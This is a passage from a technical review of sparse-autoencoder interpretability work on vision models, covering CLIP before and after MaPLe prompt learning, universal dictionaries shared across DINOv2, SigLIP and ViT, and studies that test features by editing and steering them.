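The original model classified 68.25 percent of the images correctly. With the SAE inserted and all features kept, accuracy was 64.82 percent, so the reconstruction lowers accuracy by 3.4 points even though it improves the loss. With all features removed, the model gives the same output for every image and accuracy drops to 0.1 percent, which is chance for 1,000 classes.

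They then ranked features by class activation on the training images and took the top k for each class. As k grew, accuracy rose steadily when they kept only these features and fell steadily when they removed only these. Keeping or removing the same number of random features, or of features common across the whole dataset, made little difference until k was large.

Removing random features is a weak baseline. About 149 of the 49,152 features are active on an average token, so a random hundred would include about 0.3 active ones, and removing them removes almost nothing. The comparison with common features is more informative, because those are active on many images and still matter less than the class-specific ones.

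The results for keeping features also have a problem, because the mask depends on the image's class, which a real classifier wouldn't know in advance. Restricting a picture of a hen to hen-related features helps CLIP give the right answer. These accuracies show that the top features carry information about the class, but not that CLIP could classify images with so few features. The removal results don't have this problem, because there the mask makes a correct answer less likely.

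### CLIP before and after MaPLe

MaPLe (multi-modal prompt learning) adapts CLIP to a task using a few labelled images per class. It leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and trains a small number of extra tokens, which it adds to the input and the first few layers of both the image encoder and the text encoder. Because the weights don't change, Lim and colleagues could apply the same PatchSAE to CLIP with and without the extra tokens and compare the features directly.

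Lim et al. split the classes in each of 11 datasets into a "base" half, used to train MaPLe, and a "novel" half, left out of training. For each class, they compared every feature's class activation before and after adaptation and grouped the features that ranked near the top into those that stayed high, those that dropped from high to low, and those that rose from low to high. They set the threshold for "high" from the top 50 activations and the threshold for "low" from the top 100, so a small change in activation doesn't count as a rise or a drop. The table shows the accuracy on the base classes and the average number of features per class in each group.

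| Dataset | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | High both times | High to low | Low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StanfordCars | 53.45 | 56.16 | 11.18 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 21.72 | 31.19 | 10.10 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet | 69.88 | 73.80 | 11.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Food101 | 84.85 | 87.26 | 11.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 68.74 | 77.89 | 11.20 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| UCF101 (actions) | 66.56 | 81.13 | 10.90 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
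| OxfordPets | 85.41 | 92.04 | 11.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| DTD (textures) | 53.12 | 75.17 | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 42.61 | 73.07 | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 92.57 | 97.49 | 11.25 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Flowers102 | 56.32 | 88.07 | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Accuracy on Flowers102 rises by almost 32 points after adaptation, while the top features stay practically the same. In their conference slides, Lim and colleagues single out the king protea class, whose activations before and after adaptation have a correlation of 0.99. With only the top two features kept, MaPLe identifies the flower but CLIP does not.

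They repeated the masking experiment on all 11 datasets. MaPLe consistently did better than CLIP when they kept the same number of features for both, and it hardly mattered which of the two models they used to select the features.

Lim et al. infer from this that adaptation mostly connects existing features to the right classes. In a made-up example, an image of a king protea activates two features at strengths 2 and 1. CLIP weights them by 0.1 and 0.2 for "king protea", giving a score of 0.4, and by 0.3 and 0.1 for "artichoke", giving 0.7, so it classifies the image as an artichoke. If adaptation raises the first weight for "king protea" to 0.4, that score becomes 1.0 and CLIP classifies the image correctly, although neither feature has changed.

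The accuracies on novel classes fit this account. They fell on four of the 11 datasets, including Flowers102, where accuracy went from 69.26 to 68.41 percent. If MaPLe had made the image encoder better at perceiving flowers in general, we would expect accuracy to improve somewhat on the flowers it was not trained on.

Only one layer follows the point in the image encoder where the SAE is applied, and that layer's weights do not change. The classification also depends on the text encoder's vector for each class name, which MaPLe does change. Much of the "remapping" may therefore come from changes in the class vectors, which no SAE on the image encoder can observe directly. Lim and colleagues always switched both encoders together when moving from CLIP to MaPLe. Combining the adapted text encoder with the original image encoder would show how much of the gain comes from the text side.

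### Could the SAE have found anything new?

Lim and colleagues trained PatchSAE on unadapted CLIP, so its dictionary contains only directions that were useful for reconstructing CLIP's original activations. The low-to-high group can therefore include only features already in that dictionary that become important for a class.

If adaptation adds such a direction to the activations, each feature's score changes by the dot product of that direction with the feature's encoder vector. Most of these changes would be small, and many would leave the feature inactive. Part of the new direction would end up in the reconstruction error, and the rest would appear as slight extra activity in unrelated features. Neither would add to the count of new features, so the counts in the table are weak evidence on their own that nothing new appeared.

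The masking results are better evidence, because a reconstruction can only contain directions from the dictionary. Anything else MaPLe added at layer 11 would be missing from it, and MaPLe still did better than CLIP. So the old dictionary is enough for at least part of the gain. A footnote mentions adding a "reconstruction score" when swapping activations, which could mean adding back the reconstruction error and any new directions with it. But then keeping all features would restore the original 68.25 percent exactly, and it gave 64.82.

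Lim and colleagues also trained a second SAE on MaPLe after adapting it to ImageNet. They ran the masking experiment with each SAE on each model and got consistent results across all four combinations. This is the right kind of check, but they ran it on the dataset where a difference was least likely to appear, since they had trained the first SAE on ImageNet and adaptation improved accuracy there by only 4 points. Similar masking curves also don't show that the two SAEs learned the same features. Matching the features one by one would be more direct, but it would need a baseline comparison between two SAEs trained on plain CLIP with different random seeds, since even those differ.

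EuroSAT is the obvious dataset on which to repeat the check, because it is the clearest exception in the table. Of its 11 features that are high after adaptation, 4.1 come from the low group. The main text uses EuroSAT as one of two worked examples of remapping. The appendix describes class-specific features that become active only after adaptation, and the slides caption one EuroSAT class "Adaptation introduces new concepts". Lim and colleagues leave open whether adaptation improves perception on EuroSAT.

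Satellite images are also where an SAE trained on ImageNet is most likely to lack the necessary features. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025), a later paper that uses an SAE to find biases in image datasets, recommends training the SAE on the target domain when the images differ substantially from ImageNet. The 4.1 new features on EuroSAT could therefore be an undercount.

The remapping account is well supported for MaPLe on datasets that resemble ImageNet, but this evidence doesn't justify extending it to adaptation in general. MaPLe can't change the weights that compute CLIP's features, so it is unlikely to produce new features. Full fine-tuning does change those weights, and Lim and colleagues leave it to future work.

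### How later papers labelled the features

Two later papers from the group labelled their features in different ways.

Choi and Lim automated the labelling. They trained an SAE with 32,768 features on the large version of CLIP. They dropped features whose image-level activation, the mean over all tokens, never exceeded 0.5 on any training image, because weaker features rarely showed a clear concept. They also dropped features whose average activation over the training set exceeded 0.1, because these were active on too many images. This left 3,103 features, just under 10 percent. For each one, they gave the multimodal model GPT-4o the top five images with the segmentation masks applied and asked it to name the shared concept in two or three words, ignoring the dark areas. The labelling cost about $7 in total.

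The accuracy of the masks matters because they determine the image input to GPT-4o. Choi and Lim chose the best-matching feature for each of 150 categories in ADE20K, a dataset in which people have outlined every object, and compared the masks with those outlines. The masks had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.399, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.302 for attention maps from LLaVA-NeXT, another multimodal model. The masks worked best for large regions such as lakes.

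To check the labels, Choi and Lim gave LLaVA-NeXT the same prompt they had given GPT-4o and measured how similar the two models' labels were. The average cosine similarity was 0.862 using OpenAI's text embeddings and 0.754 using CLIP's. They call this strong agreement, but the numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated labels would score. "Textured" and "knitted fringe", which differ a good deal in meaning, score 0.81 with OpenAI's embeddings. Two models given the same five masked pictures can also produce similar labels that fit those pictures but miss what the feature responds to elsewhere.

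The other paper, *CytoSAE* (Dasdelen, Lim and colleagues, 2025), relied on medical experts. It trained an SAE with PatchSAE's dictionary size on about 42,000 images of single blood cells. In the final setup, 57 percent of the features were dead, and about 2,900 had a high enough mean activation to be of interest. A specialist in cell morphology with about 15 years of experience reviewed 50 of these, drawn at random from ten clusters, five from each, to avoid cherry-picking. Dasdelen and colleagues report that the review confirmed that the SAE captures various relevant features, but they don't say how many of the 50 passed.

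In a second review, they compared two genetic subtypes of acute myeloid leukaemia and took the 50 features most characteristic of each, based on how often the features were active in patients' cells. Experts judged that 32 of the 50 features for one subtype and 10 of the 50 for the other showed something they would recognise as specific to the disease. The remaining 58 features differ between the two groups of patients but match no sign of the disease that the experts knew. They could reflect real signs that nobody has described, or differences in how the samples were stained and photographed, and top-activating images alone would not be enough to tell which.

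## Thasarathan et al. (2025): one dictionary shared by several vision models

Every dictionary described so far belongs to a single vision model. An SAE puts its features in arbitrary order, so feature 412 in one dictionary is unrelated to feature 412 in another, and someone who has explained CLIP's features has to start again for DINOv2. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one SAE on three models at once, aiming for each feature number to represent the same thing in all of them. Feature 5611, for example, responds to dogs' faces (apart from the eyes) in all three.

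Earlier methods extracted units from each model separately and then searched for matches. Thasarathan and colleagues object that this search takes too much computation with many models and provides no common set of features for translating one model's activations into another's.

They chose three models with very different training: DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's class labels, which they simply call ViT.

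### Three encoders, three decoders, one code

The universal SAE has a separate encoder and decoder for each model, because the activation vectors of different models are not comparable even when they have the same width. What the models share is the code between encoder and decoder, a list of 6,144 feature activations. If A⁽ⁱ⁾ holds the activations of model i, with one row per patch, then

$$Z = \text{TopK}\left(W_{enc}^{(i)}(A^{(i)} - b_{pre}^{(i)})\right), \qquad \hat{A}^{(j)} = Z D^{(j)}$$

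Here D⁽ʲ⁾ is the dictionary of model j, and j may equal i. A feature is therefore one position in the code together with three directions, one in each model's activation space.

The activations come from the last layer of each model. Thasarathan and colleagues dropped the class tokens because SigLIP has none. They resampled DINOv2's patch tokens to the grid of 16 × 16-pixel patches that the other two models use, so that a row of A⁽ⁱ⁾ describes the same part of the image in every model. They also standardised each model's activations to remove differences in scale. The dictionary has 6,144 entries, 8 times the largest activation width (768). Training on ImageNet took about three days on one GPU.

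### A training step

Each step goes as follows:

1. Pick one of the three models at random, say SigLIP.
2. Encode a batch of SigLIP's activations to get the code Z.
3. Decode Z with all three decoders, which gives reconstructions of what SigLIP, DINOv2 and ViT each computed for the same patches.
4. Measure the three reconstruction errors and add them up.
5. Update SigLIP's encoder and decoder, and leave the other two pairs as they are.

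With Ψ⁽ⁱ⁾ for the encoder of the chosen model and M for the number of models, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \left\| A^{(j)} - \Psi^{(i)}(A^{(i)})\, D^{(j)} \right\|_F$$

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. In their implementation, Thasarathan and colleagues replaced squared errors with absolute errors and found that this improved training and made the features more interpretable.

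A made-up example shows how this lines up the numbering. Suppose SigLIP's encoder represents yellow patches with feature 10, but in DINOv2's dictionary feature 10 is the direction for dogs' faces and feature 20 is the direction for yellow. For a yellow patch, DINOv2's decoder then returns something like a dog's face, and the error is large. The update pushes SigLIP's encoder away from feature 10 and towards feature 20. SigLIP's decoder also learns to use feature 20 for yellow, because it has to reconstruct SigLIP's activations from the new code.

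Each training step updates only the chosen encoder and decoder, so a decoder learns only from codes produced by its own model's encoder. Errors in reconstructing one model's activations from another model's code therefore change only the encoder that produced the code. Each encoder has to learn to produce codes that the other models' decoders can already use.

Encoding every model's activations at every step and decoding every code into every model would take M² reconstructions per step, which is nine for three models and a hundred for ten. Thasarathan and colleagues rejected this because memory and computation grow too quickly. Sampling one random pair of models per step takes little computation, but it converged slowly. Their scheme needs M reconstructions per step and updates encoders and decoders the same number of times. It doesn't reduce computation in the vision models themselves,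 because the loss compares the reconstructions with the activations of all three.

Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) argue in *SPARC* that the random choice can make training unstable and that nothing forces two models to use the same features for the same image. The second point follows from the loss, which rewards agreement only to the extent that it improves reconstruction.

### Reconstruction within and across models

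The table gives R² for each model when its own encoder produces the code. The last two columns show results on DTD (textures) and CelebA (celebrities' faces), which the universal SAE was not trained on.

| Model | Separate SAE, ImageNet | Universal SAE, ImageNet | Universal SAE, DTD | Universal SAE, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | about 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| DINOv2 | about 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
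| ViT | about 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

Sharing the code lowers the fraction of variance explained by roughly 0.1 for SigLIP and ViT, and by less for DINOv2. When one model's encoder produces the code and another model's decoder reconstructs activations from it, *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* reports fractions from 0.25 to 0.45, with an average of 0.33. All are above zero, so one model's code carries information about another's activations, but on average it leaves two thirds of the variance unexplained.

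Some of that loss is unavoidable because the models represent different things, and some is probably due to the method. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a universal SAE on the same three kinds of model and got 0.61 within models but only 0.20 across them. SPARC, by Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues, reached 0.41 across models in the same comparison. Zhu and Luo's own method, which learns one shared dictionary plus a private one for each model, scores 0.54 with the shared dictionary alone, but this is not comparable to the cross-model scores because each model's own activations still produce the code.

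### How to measure universality

Reconstruction scores describe the dictionary as a whole. For individual features, Thasarathan and colleagues use two measures, both based on counting the patches where a feature fires. They say a feature fires when its activation exceeds a threshold.

Firing entropy measures how evenly a feature's firings are spread over the models. If $q_{k,i}$ is the share of feature k's firings that occur in model i, then

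$$\text{FE}_k = \frac{\sum_i q_{k,i} \log (1/q_{k,i})}{\log M}$$

A feature scores 1 if it fires equally often in all three models and 0 if it fires in only one. If it fires equally often in two models and never in the third, it scores log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63. The histogram of the features' measured scores has peaks at 1 and at about 0.6. Over 1,000 of the 6,144 features are in the peak at 1, and few score below 0.2.

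A feature can have high firing entropy even if it fires on different patches in each model. For example, a feature that fires on 300 patches of grass in DINOv2 and 300 patches of sky in each of the other models scores 1. The co-fire proportion measures agreement as the share of a feature's firings in one model that happen on patches where the feature fires in all three. Over the 1,000 features most important for reconstruction, it averages 0.344 for SigLIP, 0.326 for ViT and 0.266 for DINOv2. The highest proportions, for about a hundred features, are between 0.5 and 0.8.

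So even the most important features, when they fire in one model, usually don't fire in at least one of the others. Thasarathan and colleagues take DINOv2's lower figure as a sign that SigLIP and ViT share more with each other. That may be true, but a co-fire requires all three models, so the measure can't show what two of them share without the third. Counting co-fires separately for each pair would show this.

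Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues tested more directly whether a feature means the same thing in different models. For each feature in each model, they took the 50 images from Open Images, a labelled dataset, that activated the feature most, and counted their labels. To compare models, they added up the smaller count for each label and divided by the sum of the larger counts. If one model's images have 40 cat labels and 10 dog labels, and another's have 20 and 30, the score is (20 + 10) / (40 + 30), or about 0.43. The universal SAE averaged 0.22 and SPARC 0.80. SPARC adds up each feature's scores across the models before picking the k highest, so every model has to use the same features for an image.

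The 0.22 probably makes the method look worse than it is. This comparison used DINOv2 and CLIP's image and text encoders, so one of the three inputs was a caption. The universal SAE also reconstructed DINOv2's activations with an R² of 0.11, against 0.77 in the original study, which suggests that the training went badly. Thasarathan and colleagues warn that their method is sensitive to its settings when more models are involved. Still, the result is a reason to check a feature in each model before assuming that it means the same thing in all of them.

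### Are universal features the important ones?

Importance here means contribution to reconstruction. Thasarathan and colleagues define the energy of a feature as

$$\text{Energy}(k) = \left\| \mathbb{E}[Z_k]\, D_k \right\|_2^2$$

which is the squared length of the feature's direction after multiplying it by the feature's average activation. Across all features, energy and the number of co-fires have a correlation of 0.63. Among features with more than 1,000 co-fires, it rises to 0.89. Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important features are also highly universal.

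Part of this correlation is built in, because both quantities grow with how often a feature fires. Suppose two features are equally strong when active, have directions of equal length, and are equally universal, with half the firings of each being co-fires. If one fires ten times as often as the other, it has ten times the co-fires and, because the average activation is squared, a hundred times the energy. Correlating energy with the co-fire *proportion* would avoid this problem. Energy also doesn't measure whether the vision model uses a feature.

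Training also favours universal features. Thasarathan and colleagues point out that a feature that helps reconstruct the activations of three models lowers the loss more than a feature that helps with only one. The number of universal features in this dictionary is therefore a poor estimate of how much the three models have in common.

### Overlap with separately trained SAEs

Thasarathan and colleagues also trained a separate SAE on each model to test whether the universal SAE finds the same features as ordinary ones. They paired the directions in the two dictionaries one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest overall cosine similarity, and counted a pair as a match if its similarity exceeded 0.5. By this standard, 38 percent of the features matched for ViT, 26 percent for DINOv2 and 23 percent for SigLIP, compared with none for random directions.

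The 1,000 features with the most co-fires had closer matches, with an average similarity of 0.65 for DINOv2, 0.52 for ViT and 0.40 for SigLIP. So the features that fire together most often are also more likely to be learned in separate training.

Thasarathan and colleagues infer from the low overall overlap that universal training finds features that separate training may miss. But they don't compare two ordinary SAEs trained on the same model with different random seeds. The Kempner Institute's SAEs agreed poorly across seeds once all features were counted, so any second training run might give an overlap of 23 to 38 percent.

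### Coordinated activation maximisation

A shared numbering makes it possible to ask each model for its own picture of the same feature. Thasarathan and colleagues use activation maximisation, another name for Fry's feature visualisation, and run it once per model for the same feature number k:

$$x_\star^{(i)} = \arg\max_x \; Z_k^{(i)}(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

The term R(x) penalises unnatural images, and λ sets its weight. The optimisation keeps the strengths of the image's spatial frequencies fixed and changes only their phase, which determines where edges and shapes fall. Each model's image comes from a separate optimisation, and only the feature number links the images.

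For many features the three images plainly show the same thing, such as curves, crosses, round objects or keypads. The differences are more interesting:

- DINOv2's images for simple shapes and textures have a much larger scale than those of the other two models, and its curve feature responds most strongly to large curves.
- The feature for brown grass is active on grass in photographs, but for some of the models the generated image also contains birds.

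Someone who looked only at the photographs would have called the second feature "brown grass" and missed the birds. But these are a few selected examples, and Fry found that such images depend heavily on the settings. The difference in scale might also have a technical cause, such as DINOv2's different patch size. Repeating the optimisation at several image resolutions would help rule that out.

### Does only DINOv2 represent depth and perspective?

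Features with low firing entropy fire almost entirely in one model. Among these, Thasarathan and colleagues found several that fire only in DINOv2 and concern scene geometry. Features 3715 and 4189 follow lines that converge towards a vanishing point. Features 3003 and 2562 respond to scenes viewed at an angle, from the left and from the right. Others respond to groups of objects at varying depths, to surfaces that slope uphill, and to the top faces and corners of box-like objects.

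The features specific to SigLIP are consistent with its training on text. One fires on star shapes and on the written word "star", and another on musical instruments and printed notes.

Thasarathan and colleagues argue that DINOv2 learns geometric features because both of its training tasks, the one with crops and the one with hidden patches, reward encoding how a scene is laid out. Zhu and Luo's results are consistent with this. In their private dictionaries, DINOv2's features emphasise geometric structure, while ViT's mostly capture textures and fragments of shapes that help to tell classes apart. This comparison also rests on looking at example images.

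Ferrando and colleagues dispute that such features are unique to DINOv2. They had generated text explanations of a SigLIP dictionary's features, partly by steering a vision-language model, and they searched these explanations for depth and perspective. One feature was described as a "Blurred, out-of-focus background" that creates a sense of depth, and another as a "Long, receding perspective created by converging lines". They call the findings anecdotal.

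The perspective feature is the better counterexample, since its description closely resembles those of DINOv2's features 3715 and 4189. The depth feature is less convincing because a blurred background comes from the camera's focus, and a model could detect it without representing how far away anything is. In both cases the evidence is a description that matched a search, and it may not accurately describe what the feature responds to.

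The two studies also examined different models and layers. Ferrando and colleagues trained their SAE on a middle layer of Gemma 3's SigLIP encoder, which processes images of 896 × 896 pixels. Thasarathan and colleagues used the last layer of a smaller SigLIP. Both could be right if SigLIP represents perspective halfway through the network but not at the end, where its training rewards only a good match with a caption.

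Even for the last layer, the universal SAE shows only that SigLIP's encoder doesn't use entry 3715, not that SigLIP lacks a perspective feature. SigLIP's perspective feature might be under another entry, since the training encourages a common numbering but doesn't guarantee it. The signal might also be too weak to get into the top k, or be part of the variance that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

The number of features that seem to belong to one model also depends heavily on the method. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues compared the universal SAE with SPARC on the same three encoders and the same images. They found that 17.7 percent of the universal SAE's features were active in just one encoder, while none of SPARC's were. SPARC's result doesn't settle how many such features exist either, because its design nearly rules them out.

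### What would decide it

A convincing test would train separate SAEs on the last layer of the same SigLIP model that Thasarathan and colleagues used, with several random seeds, and then on earlier layers. For each of DINOv2's geometric features, one could look for the SigLIP feature whose activations correlate best with it across patches. Two SAEs trained on DINOv2 with different seeds would show how high a correlation to expect when the feature certainly exists.

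Artificial images, like those Gorton used for curves, would be even better, because perspective, unlike a concept such as France, can be varied in small, exact steps. A researcher could render a corridor, move its vanishing point a few degrees at a time, and compare the feature's responses with its response to a flat pattern that has the same lines and textures but no convergence. A real perspective feature should respond to the convergence whatever the corridor is made of.

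Neither approach can show whether the model lacks the information or the SAE failed to find it. One could test this by training a simple linear classifier to predict the vanishing point's position from SigLIP's raw activations. If the classifier succeeds where no SAE feature does, the dictionary is missing information that the model has. If it fails at the last layer but succeeds at a middle layer, that would reconcile the two studies.

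Until then, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that this dictionary has geometric entries that fire in DINOv2's last layer but not in the last layers of SigLIP or ViT.

### One explanation for three models

The universal SAE has 6,144 features, whereas three separate SAEs of this size would have 18,432 in total. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues give this reduction as a main reason for sharing a dictionary, because an expert can analyse a feature once instead of once per model.

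Sharing a dictionary saves work only where an explanation carries over between models. It should carry over for a feature that fires on the same patches in all three. For a feature that co-fires a third of the time, a name based on DINOv2's top-activating images may be wrong for SigLIP, and checking it means looking at SigLIP's images too. Looking at three grids for every feature brings the total back to 18,432. Firing entropy and the co-fire proportion can help by showing which features need a separate look in each model, and computing them for the whole dictionary takes little compute.

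Zhu and Luo also object that a universal SAE only gives features the same numbers across models, while each model keeps its own directions for them. This is a problem for someone who wants to reuse a direction from one model in another, but less so for explanation, where a shared number is enough if the feature responds to the same images in each model.

Thasarathan and colleagues named their features by looking at images, as Fry did, because their method does not produce explanations. Their examples cover about three dozen of the 6,144 features. They report that a small percentage of features could not be interpreted, but they do not give a count.

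## Stevens et al. and Joseph et al. (2025): testing features by changing them

Top-activating images show what tends to be present when a feature is strongly active, but not what activated it or whether its activity affects what the model does afterwards.

Even the location of an activation can mislead, because attention mixes information across the whole image. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced the activations of CLIP features back to the patches that caused them, which were often not the patches where the features were most active. One feature seemed to respond to an open mouth, but it activated only when the picture also contained eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" describes it better. When they inserted patches into images to test the method, the patches it had picked restored or suppressed the activation more effectively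 than the most active patches did.

A feature's effect on the output is even harder to infer from photographs. Suppose every blue jay in a dataset sits on a birch branch, and the model has one feature for blue feathers and another for birch. Both are active on exactly the same images and correlate equally well with the answer "blue jay". If the classifier gives the birch feature a weight of zero, only the feather feature affects the answer, but the activations are the same as they would be if both did. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes this argument formally for language models. Correlations, differences between class averages and similar scores can't determine what an intervention will do, even with unlimited data.

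Stevens and colleagues therefore propose the equivalent of a gene knockout, in which the researcher switches a feature off and observes what changes.

### Editing one feature

Their procedure has six steps:

1. Encode the activation vector x to get the feature activations f, and decode them to get the reconstruction x̂.
2. Compute the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂.
3. Change the value of one feature in f.
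4. Decode the changed list to get a new reconstruction x̂′.
5. Add the error back: x′ = x̂′ + e.
6. Run the rest of the model on x′ and compare the output with the output for x.

In Lim and colleagues' test, the SAE's reconstruction errors lowered CLIP's accuracy. Step 5 keeps such errors from affecting the comparison. If no feature changes, x′ equals x, so any difference in the output comes from the edit.

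Most of the algebra cancels. If feature k has direction d_k and its value changes from f_k to f_k′, then

$$x' = x + (f_k' - f_k)\, d_k$$

In the two-dimensional example from earlier, the TopK SAE represents (1, 1) with the third feature at 1.4 and returns (0.84, 1.12), so the error is (0.16, −0.12). Halving the feature to 0.7 gives (0.42, 0.56), and adding the error gives (0.58, 0.44). The result equals (1, 1) minus 0.7 times the feature's direction, (0.6, 0.8). Editing a feature is therefore the same as steering, which adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations.

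The encoder only supplies the starting value f_k. So a label based on top-activating images describes when the encoder responds, while the edit tests what the decoder's direction does. These can differ. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a study of SAEs on a toy model, warns that a direction can match a property exactly even though the encoder never activates it when that property is present.

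### From a bird's wing to a hypothesis

Stevens and colleagues trained one SAE on CLIP and one on DINOv2, using layer 11 of 12 in each. Each SAE learned from 100 million activation vectors from ImageNet. To have an output to compare, they also trained a simple linear predictor on top of each vision model:

- For CLIP, a classifier assigns one of 200 bird species to each photograph. It is right on 79.9 percent of the validation images.
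- For DINOv2, a segmentation head assigns one of 151 classes to each patch of a scene. Its mean intersection over union is 35.1 percent. This measure divides the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class by their combined area, and averages the result over classes. They acknowledge that the best methods do better, but consider it sufficient for testing edits.

In their web demo, a user selects image patches, such as those covering a blue jay's wing. The tool adds up the feature activations over these patches and shows example images for the strongest features. The user guesses what a feature represents, changes its value and checks whether the prediction changes as expected. The table shows the four bird examples.

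| Species predicted before | Feature suppressed | Species predicted after |
|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | blue feathers | Clark's nutcracker |
| Tropical kingbird | yellow feathers | Gray kingbird |
| Canada warbler | black necklace on the chest | Wilson's warbler |
| Purple finch | red feathers | Field sparrow |

In every case, the newly predicted species resembles the original one but lacks the suppressed marking. This is a much better result than just making the classifier fail, since it could have predicted any of 199 wrong species.

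In the segmentation examples, suppressing a sand feature changed the predicted labels for a beach to "earth, ground" and "water". Suppressing a bed feature changed the label for the pillows to "pillow" and the label for the bedspread to "table". Features for paintings and toilets also worked as expected. Suppressing a car feature removed both the cars and a van from the predicted scene, so "car" is probably too narrow a label for that feature.

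Stevens and colleagues suppressed these features on all patches, and the predictions for the rest of the scene barely changed. They conclude that the features are functionally independent. The strength of this evidence depends on what "suppress" means. If it means setting the feature to zero, a patch where the feature was already zero receives no edit, and its prediction could change only through attention in the one remaining layer. The predictions would then be stable mostly because the sand feature was inactive away from the sand. If it means pushing the feature below zero, the edit changes every patch, and the stable predictions are stronger evidence of independence.

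### Why the label may still be wrong

The blue jay edit shows that the direction affects the classifier's choice for that photograph. It is weaker evidence for the label "blue feathers", because a feature for blue jays as a species could have produced the same result. A similar bird is the natural second choice once the evidence for a blue jay is removed.

More edits could help show whether the feature represents blue feathers or blue jays. Suppressing it on an indigo bunting, another blue bird, should change the prediction only if it represents blue feathers. Adding it to a gray bird should favour blue species in general if it represents blue feathers, and blue jays in particular if it represents blue jays. The paper illustrates each bird feature with a single photograph, so it doesn't rule out the alternative. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) addresses the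 general problem by repeating the same intervention in many contexts to see whether its effects have a consistent structure.

A label based on the texts that activate a feature most can fail to describe what steering the feature does. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) examined features in two small language models. Judging by the texts that activated them most, the features appeared to represent an AI's disclaimers about itself. But steering them made one model switch to a contemplative voice and the other to a collective "we".

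The same paper compared edits along feature directions with equally large edits along random directions. Only the edits along feature directions hurt performance on unrelated tasks, so the size of the edit couldn't explain the damage. The bird examples lack this control. A random edit as large as the one that removed "blue feathers" would show whether the blue jay prediction was simply fragile.

If an edit changes nothing, the feature may still matter. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of language models, gives two reasons why removing a feature can understate its importance. Several features may represent the same concept, so the others remain after one is removed. The model may also recover the information from other tokens. Both seem likely in images. For example, a blue bird can cover many patches, and several features may represent its colour.

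A changed class name gives little information about what an edit did. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) instead converts the edited activations of a vision transformer back into an image, so that a person can see the effect. It starts from a feature of the class token, uses gradients to find the patch features that support it, and edits the patches along a combination of those features' directions. The supporting features can differ in when they activate and in what they do when edited, so one name for the whole group would miss those differences.

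Stevens and colleagues report editing nine features. Counting those they only display or compare, they discuss about two dozen of the 49,152 features in the two dictionaries. They don't report how many edits failed, and they say finding features worth editing still requires manual exploration.

### Accidents in CLIP and DINOv2

Their comparison of the two models uses only activations, not edits. Besides the Brazil feature described earlier, CLIP has one for Germany, which responds to the Brandenburg Gate, the national football team's kit and Oktoberfest but not to the Belgian flag. Another responds to American symbols, including a portrait of George Washington, but not to a portrait of Louis XIV.

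The most abstract example is CLIP-24K/20652, which responds to accidents, including photographs of car crashes, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. Stevens and colleagues found no feature in DINOv2 that covers accidents across visual styles. The closest one they found doesn't respond reliably to these pictures, and its top images from ImageNet don't show crashes. DINOv2 does have features for parts of the scene, such as crumpled metal in photographs.

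As with the country features, they attribute the difference to CLIP's training on text, since captions can group pictures that look nothing alike. They also suggest that this difference is one reason some vision-language models work better with both encoders than with one. The explanation is plausible, but DINOv2 may represent accidents even if its SAE has no feature for them. The claim that only DINOv2 represents perspective has the same weakness.

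### Measuring steerability

Choosing a feature, guessing its meaning and editing it by hand takes too long for a whole dictionary. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) automated the part that doesn't require guessing what a feature means. They set a feature to a high value on all patches and measured how much CLIP's output changed.

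They trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of a version of CLIP with 32 × 32-pixel patches. Each dictionary has 49,152 features. To describe the output, they compared each image's vector with the text vectors of 5,000 words and turned the similarities into probabilities. Let P_i(v) be the probability of word v for image i, and let P̃_i(v) be its probability after steering feature f. The steerability of the feature is then

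$$S_f = \sum_v \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{i \in I} \left(\tilde{P}_i(v) - P_i(v)\right)^2$$

where I is the set of images. The sum over words is implicit in their own formula.

Suppose the probability is initially spread thinly over all the words. If steering moves it all to one word, the score is close to 1. If steering splits it equally between two words, the score is 2 × 0.5² = 0.5, and if it splits it equally among ten, the score is 0.1. Joseph and colleagues call a feature steerable if its score exceeds 0.10, so a feature that favours nine words equally still qualifies.

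Squaring the change also means lost probability counts as much as gained probability. If CLIP gives each image's subject a probability of 0.5 and steering spreads that probability over thousands of other words, the score is about 0.25, although no word becomes noticeably more likely. A high score therefore shows a large effect but not necessarily a specific one.

Joseph et al. tested 12,000 features from an ordinary ReLU SAE on layer 11, at a steering strength of 150, beyond which the output stopped changing. Of these, 1,322 (11 percent) were steerable, including about 100 that were "perfectly" steerable, meaning that nearly all the probability went to one word. If the sample is representative, the whole dictionary has roughly 5,400 steerable features. They report that 10 to 15 percent of features are steerable in CLIP's deeper layers, but don't give a separate figure for each layer.

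One feature puts all the probability on "dragon". Another, which they call "apache", spreads it over words about helicopters, such as "aircraft" and "rescue". A third gives high probability to "sand", "desert" and "beach" but also to "ring" and "mouse", and they suspect that the right word isn't among the 5,000.

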